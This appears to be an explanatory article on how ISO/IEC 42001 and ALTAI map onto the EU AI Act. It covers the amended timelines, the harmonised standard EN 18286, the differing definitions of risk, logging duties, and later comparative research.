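Article 10 and the ISO series would match well at the level of activities, since both are about managing the data used to build AI systems. The result therefore suggests that activities can match well even when requirements do not match directly. The ISO series could still be useful to a provider. Part of the difficulty is that the Act names practices such as data collection without defining them, so a modeller has little to match the detailed ISO requirements against. Aiyankovil and colleagues proposed using the ISO texts to supply the missing definitions.

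### What copyright keeps out of view

Other people can check such a mapping only if they can see both sides of it, but ISO's texts are copyrighted. The project's website, ADAPT Centre's *The Trustworthy AI Requirements (TAIR) Ontology*, therefore offers a full-access version and a restricted version that leaves out the descriptions of requirements from copyrighted documents. Readers of the restricted version can see that an article of the Act is linked to an ISO requirement, but they have to buy the standard to read the requirement and dispute the link.

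Mock and colleagues faced a similar restriction because the draft they analysed was not public. They had it only through the German committee, so they described its contents in an overview and comparison tables. Most readers in 2021 could not have checked the group's judgement that the controls were sufficient.

The restriction affects the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 more than the harmonised structure. ISO publishes the harmonised structure in its rules for writing standards, so researchers can discuss its clauses fairly freely, but this part of the comparison is the least specific to AI. The controls are not in those rules, yet they contain most of what corresponds to ALTAI and to Articles 10 to 15. Hernandez and Lewis thought that open mappings could help civil society organisations monitor how the Act protects fundamental rights, but that the mappings would reach their full potential only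 if harmonised standards were free to read.

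## How the comparison stands against the final law and standards

The 2022 paper used drafts of the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, both of which are now final. Following ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough to satisfy the Act. The work a company does to meet the standard still helps with compliance, though it is harder to say how much.

### What changed after 2022

The EU published the AI Act on 12 July 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August. Articles 9 to 15 and Article 17 kept their numbers and subjects, so a mapping of activities made from the draft needs fairly few changes for those articles. Some neighbouring articles have new numbers. For example, the duty to correct, withdraw or recall a faulty system was in Article 21 of the proposal and is now in Article 20.

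The legislators also added to the Commission's proposal, including a definition of risk and a chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots. Another addition, Article 27, requires public bodies and some other users of high-risk systems to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. ALTAI had recommended in 2020 that such an assessment be done before answering its questions.

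Then the EU changed the timetable. Parliament and the Council agreed on an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in May 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, gives the new dates:

- The rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- The rules for AI in products under older EU safety law apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

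The company that sells software for screening job applicants therefore has until December 2027. The preamble to the amending law, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, cites delays in preparing standards. The Commission asked for them by April 2025 and then by August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both deadlines.

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Its Annex A contains 38 controls under nine objectives and is normative, meaning it is part of the requirements. An organisation may still leave out a control, but it must justify the omission in writing. Mock and colleagues had described the controls in the 2021 draft as recommendations. The published standard also gives the AI system impact assessment its own clause (6.1.4), whereas the 2021 draft let organisations include it in their risk assessment.

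ALTAI's standing has changed least, as it is still voluntary. Article 95 of the final Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct, which may draw on the EU's ethics guidelines, the source of ALTAI's seven requirements. The article also mentions environmental sustainability and accessibility for people with disabilities. Much of what ALTAI covers and Articles 9 to 15 omit is therefore in the Act, but only as voluntary measures.

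### A European standard, but not a harmonised one

The European committee JTC 21 concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover everything in Article 17, and it began a separate standard, prEN 18286 ("prEN" marks a European draft). In 2024 the law firm DLA Piper had expected ISO/IEC 42001 to become a harmonised standard. This was reasonable at the time because the standard was new, its structure resembled a quality management system, and JTC 21 can adopt international standards.

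Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the new project was approved in October 2024 and that the public consultation took place between October 2025 and January 2026. The European standards bodies adopted the final text, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October. It is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act.

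JTC 21 also adopted ISO/IEC 42001, in the spring of 2026, as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. Britain's standards body, BSI, confirms that the European edition has no technical differences from the 2023 text. The "EN" makes it a European standard but not a harmonised one. The catalogue entry from the Estonian standards body EVS (2026) lists "None" under related directives or regulations. In its entry for the Irish edition, *I.S. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), NSAI warns buyers that only standards cited in the Official Journal give a presumption of conformity.

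EN 18286 has a different purpose from ISO/IEC 42001. The law firm CMS notes that the 2025 draft ties "quality" to compliance with the law and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas quality standards usually tie it to customer satisfaction. EN 18286 applies to providers of any size or location who put AI systems on the EU market, while ISO/IEC 42001 is for anyone who provides or uses AI. The contents list of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) also has separate groups of definitions for management systems and for the AI Act. This addresses a problem identified by Hernandez and Lewis, who matched the vocabulary of ISO/IEC 42001 to the proposed Act and found that "risk" was the only shared term.

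The legal protection EN 18286 gives is less certain than its announcement suggests. Article 40, as adopted in 2024, attaches the presumption of conformity to the requirements that end at Article 15, so DLA Piper's point about the draft also applies to the final law. The Commission cited EN 18286 and so evidently considers it adequate for Article 17. In *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), CEN-CENELEC promises companies "a clearer route to demonstrate conformity", which is true whether or not the presumption covers Article 17.

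Quality management is also only one of ten areas in which the European Commission requested standards, according to its *General FAQ*. Even if JTC 21 had accepted ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, a provider would have needed something else for most of the other nine. The table shows the main standards listed in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026).

| Subject | Articles of the Act | European standard |
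|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Datasets and bias | 10 | prEN 18284, prEN 18283 |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | 12 to 14 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 |

Only EN 18286 was finished by late October 2026. To speed up the rest, the standards bodies decided to skip the usual final vote on six of the most delayed drafts and publish them after a positive vote in the consultation. They aimed to finish by the end of 2026.

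### Two meanings of risk

ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve as the Act's standard mainly because it defines risk differently. The Act defines risk in terms of harm, which Article 9 ties to health, safety or fundamental rights, while ISO usually defines it in terms of an organisation's objectives. The published ISO/IEC 42001 shortens ISO's usual definition to "effect of uncertainty", whether positive or negative, according to the sample in iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*.

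Dropping "on objectives" has a limited effect, because clause 6.1.2 still requires the organisation to identify risks that "aid or prevent" achieving its AI objectives. Under the standard's definitions, the organisation sets those objectives itself.

Suppose the screening company is considering an update that lets its customers process twice as many applications but also more often rejects qualified applicants over fifty. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company can include both effects in its risk assessment and decides how to weigh them against its objectives. Under Article 9, the extra applications don't count. The company has to eliminate or reduce the harm to older applicants as far as is technically feasible, and any remaining risk must be acceptable.

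Clause 6.1.2 of the published standard also requires the organisation to assess the consequences of each risk for individuals and societies, which would include those applicants, and clause 6.1.4 requires it to take account of the impact assessment. If the company adopted "no unlawful discrimination against applicants" as one of its AI objectives, its ISO risk assessment would look much like the one in Article 9. But that objective would come from the Act, and a company that chose different objectives could hold the same certificate.

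The ISO approach has an advantage where the Act's list of high-risk uses is too short. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* explains that a system's high-risk status depends mostly on whether its intended purpose is on a list drawn up in advance, and critics argue that such a list can misjudge the actual danger. An AI system outside Annex III can still do serious harm. A company following ISO/IEC 42001 would have to assess that system if the company's management system covered it, but Article 9 would not apply.

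### Logging in both texts

Both texts deal with event logs, the automatic records of what a system did and when. At the level of activities they match well, since in both cases somebody keeps logs. The details differ:

| | AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | ISO/IEC 42001, control A.6.2.8 and its guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | The organisation decides in which phases to keep logs, but at least while the system is in use |
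| Which events | Those that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system after sale and in use | The organisation chooses; the guidance suggests, for example, the time of each use and outputs outside the intended range |
| How long | At least six months for logs under the provider's control, unless other law provides otherwise | As long as the intended use requires, within the organisation's own retention policy |
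| Leaving it out | Not possible for a high-risk system | Possible with a written justification |

Suppose the screening company hosts the software for its customers and therefore controls the logs. It records every use and every unusual score, and its policy is to delete the records after sixty days. This is compatible with the wording of the ISO control. But if an applicant challenges a rejection in the fourth month, the records that might explain it are gone. The company breached Article 19 when it first deleted the logs, whether or not anyone complained.

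A good auditor might notice that a sixty-day retention period is too short. The ISO guidance mentions that legal requirements on retention can apply, and a company that has done clause 4.2 properly should have the AI Act on its list. But the auditor would need to know the Act, because its six-month minimum is not in the standard.

Logging is a property of the product, so it is covered by prEN 18229-1 rather than EN 18286. Another draft, prEN ISO/IEC 24970, deals specifically with AI system logging and is meant to support prEN 18229-1.

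Better records may not be enough for some systems. Nannini and colleagues studied AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement and whose behaviour can drift as they adapt. They conclude that high-risk agents whose drift cannot be traced do not currently have a way to meet the Act's essential requirements. A developer of such an agent could have a certified management system and still be unable to lawfully sell the agent in the EU for a high-risk use once the rules apply.

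### The case for the standard as a base

ISO/IEC 42001 can still help a provider. A company that follows it has already decided who is responsible for its AI systems, trained those people, brought its documents under control and set up internal audits. It would need most of these things for Article 17 anyway. The standard's introduction says, more modestly, that a conforming organisation "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability".

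Mock and colleagues made a stronger claim about the 2021 draft, but it applied only to the AI-specific parts of Article 17. JTC 21 was looking for a standard that covered the whole article, so its later conclusion does not necessarily contradict their claim.

The design of EN 18286 also helps the case. According to CMS, companies can build the draft's requirements into existing quality systems, such as those for medical devices or cars, as long as they add all of its controls. CMS does not give ISO/IEC 42001 as an example, but if a car maker's quality system can be extended in this way, an AI management system presumably can be too.

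Colorado's original AI law recognised ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's risk management framework as a basis for a legal defence, as *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* recounts. The state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. The EU never offered companies a comparable defence, but Colorado's original law shows that a legislature can reward good management without treating it as full compliance.

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* is the most direct successor to the 2022 comparison, with the NIST framework in place of ALTAI. Its author, Vinod Dhiman, examined the official texts and the literature on them, and concluded that the tables companies commonly use to match clauses to articles are incomplete and sometimes misleading. These tables give the impression that the three texts are more or less interchangeable. Dhiman finds that, whatever vocabulary is used, the texts differ in legal force, in what they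 govern (an AI system, a risk management function and an organisation) and in how they determine risk.

Dhiman still thinks that a company can use one set of controls and one body of evidence for all three. The proposal sorts the work into eight areas of governance and traces each control back to its source, but it keeps the three risk assessments separate. The screening software could be high-risk under the Act, because recruitment is on the list, but moderate-risk in the company's own ISO assessment. The company would record both results rather than average them. Dhiman works through two high-risk examples, a system that supports clinical decisions and one that scores credit applicants.

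The same article states explicitly that certification and legal conformity are not interchangeable. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. The auditor examines the organisation, whereas the Act's duties apply to placing a particular system on the market and using it. A certified company that launches a second product therefore has to meet the Act's requirements for that product too, even if its last audit was recent.

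Supporters of the standard have mostly compared texts, which weakens their case. Dhiman describes the taxonomy as conceptual and not yet validated in long-term field studies. It would be more informative to know how many of the documents required by Article 17 a certified company already had when it started preparing for the Act, and how many it had to rewrite.

### Golpayegani's later work

Golpayegani's 2025 thesis treated the ISO/IEC standards as strong candidates for harmonisation, although JTC 21 had already started work on prEN 18286. The prediction has not come true for ISO/IEC 42001, but it may for other standards, since the logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 is part of the European programme. Her criticism of ISO's approach to risk in the thesis has held up better, since it is close to the objection that counted most against ISO/IEC 42001.

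Her most recent comparison, *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026), instead examines what international bodies mean by successful AI. The team collected 13 documents from 2018 to 2025. Eight came from the EU, including ALTAI and the final AI Act, and the others came from the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe. A legal researcher coded six by hand, and software that groups sentences by topic processed all 13. ALTAI was not among the six, so only the software's results represent it. The two methods produced 157 concepts, which the team arranged into ten themes.

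This is nearly the reverse of the earlier method, which compared activities and avoided principles. The 2026 team looked for broad themes, and experts in law, computer science and social science interpreted them by going back to the source texts. The method suits documents that set out hopes for AI, but a provider could not use it to find out which duties it has already met.

The collection contains no ISO standards, so the paper does not revisit how well ISO/IEC 42001 fits the Act. It does take its definition of accountability from ALTAI, which links accountability to processes that outsiders can audit and redress for people who are harmed. Golpayegani and colleagues recommend that policymakers move beyond high-level principles and close gaps in accountability and coordination between the many organisations that build, supply and use an AI system.
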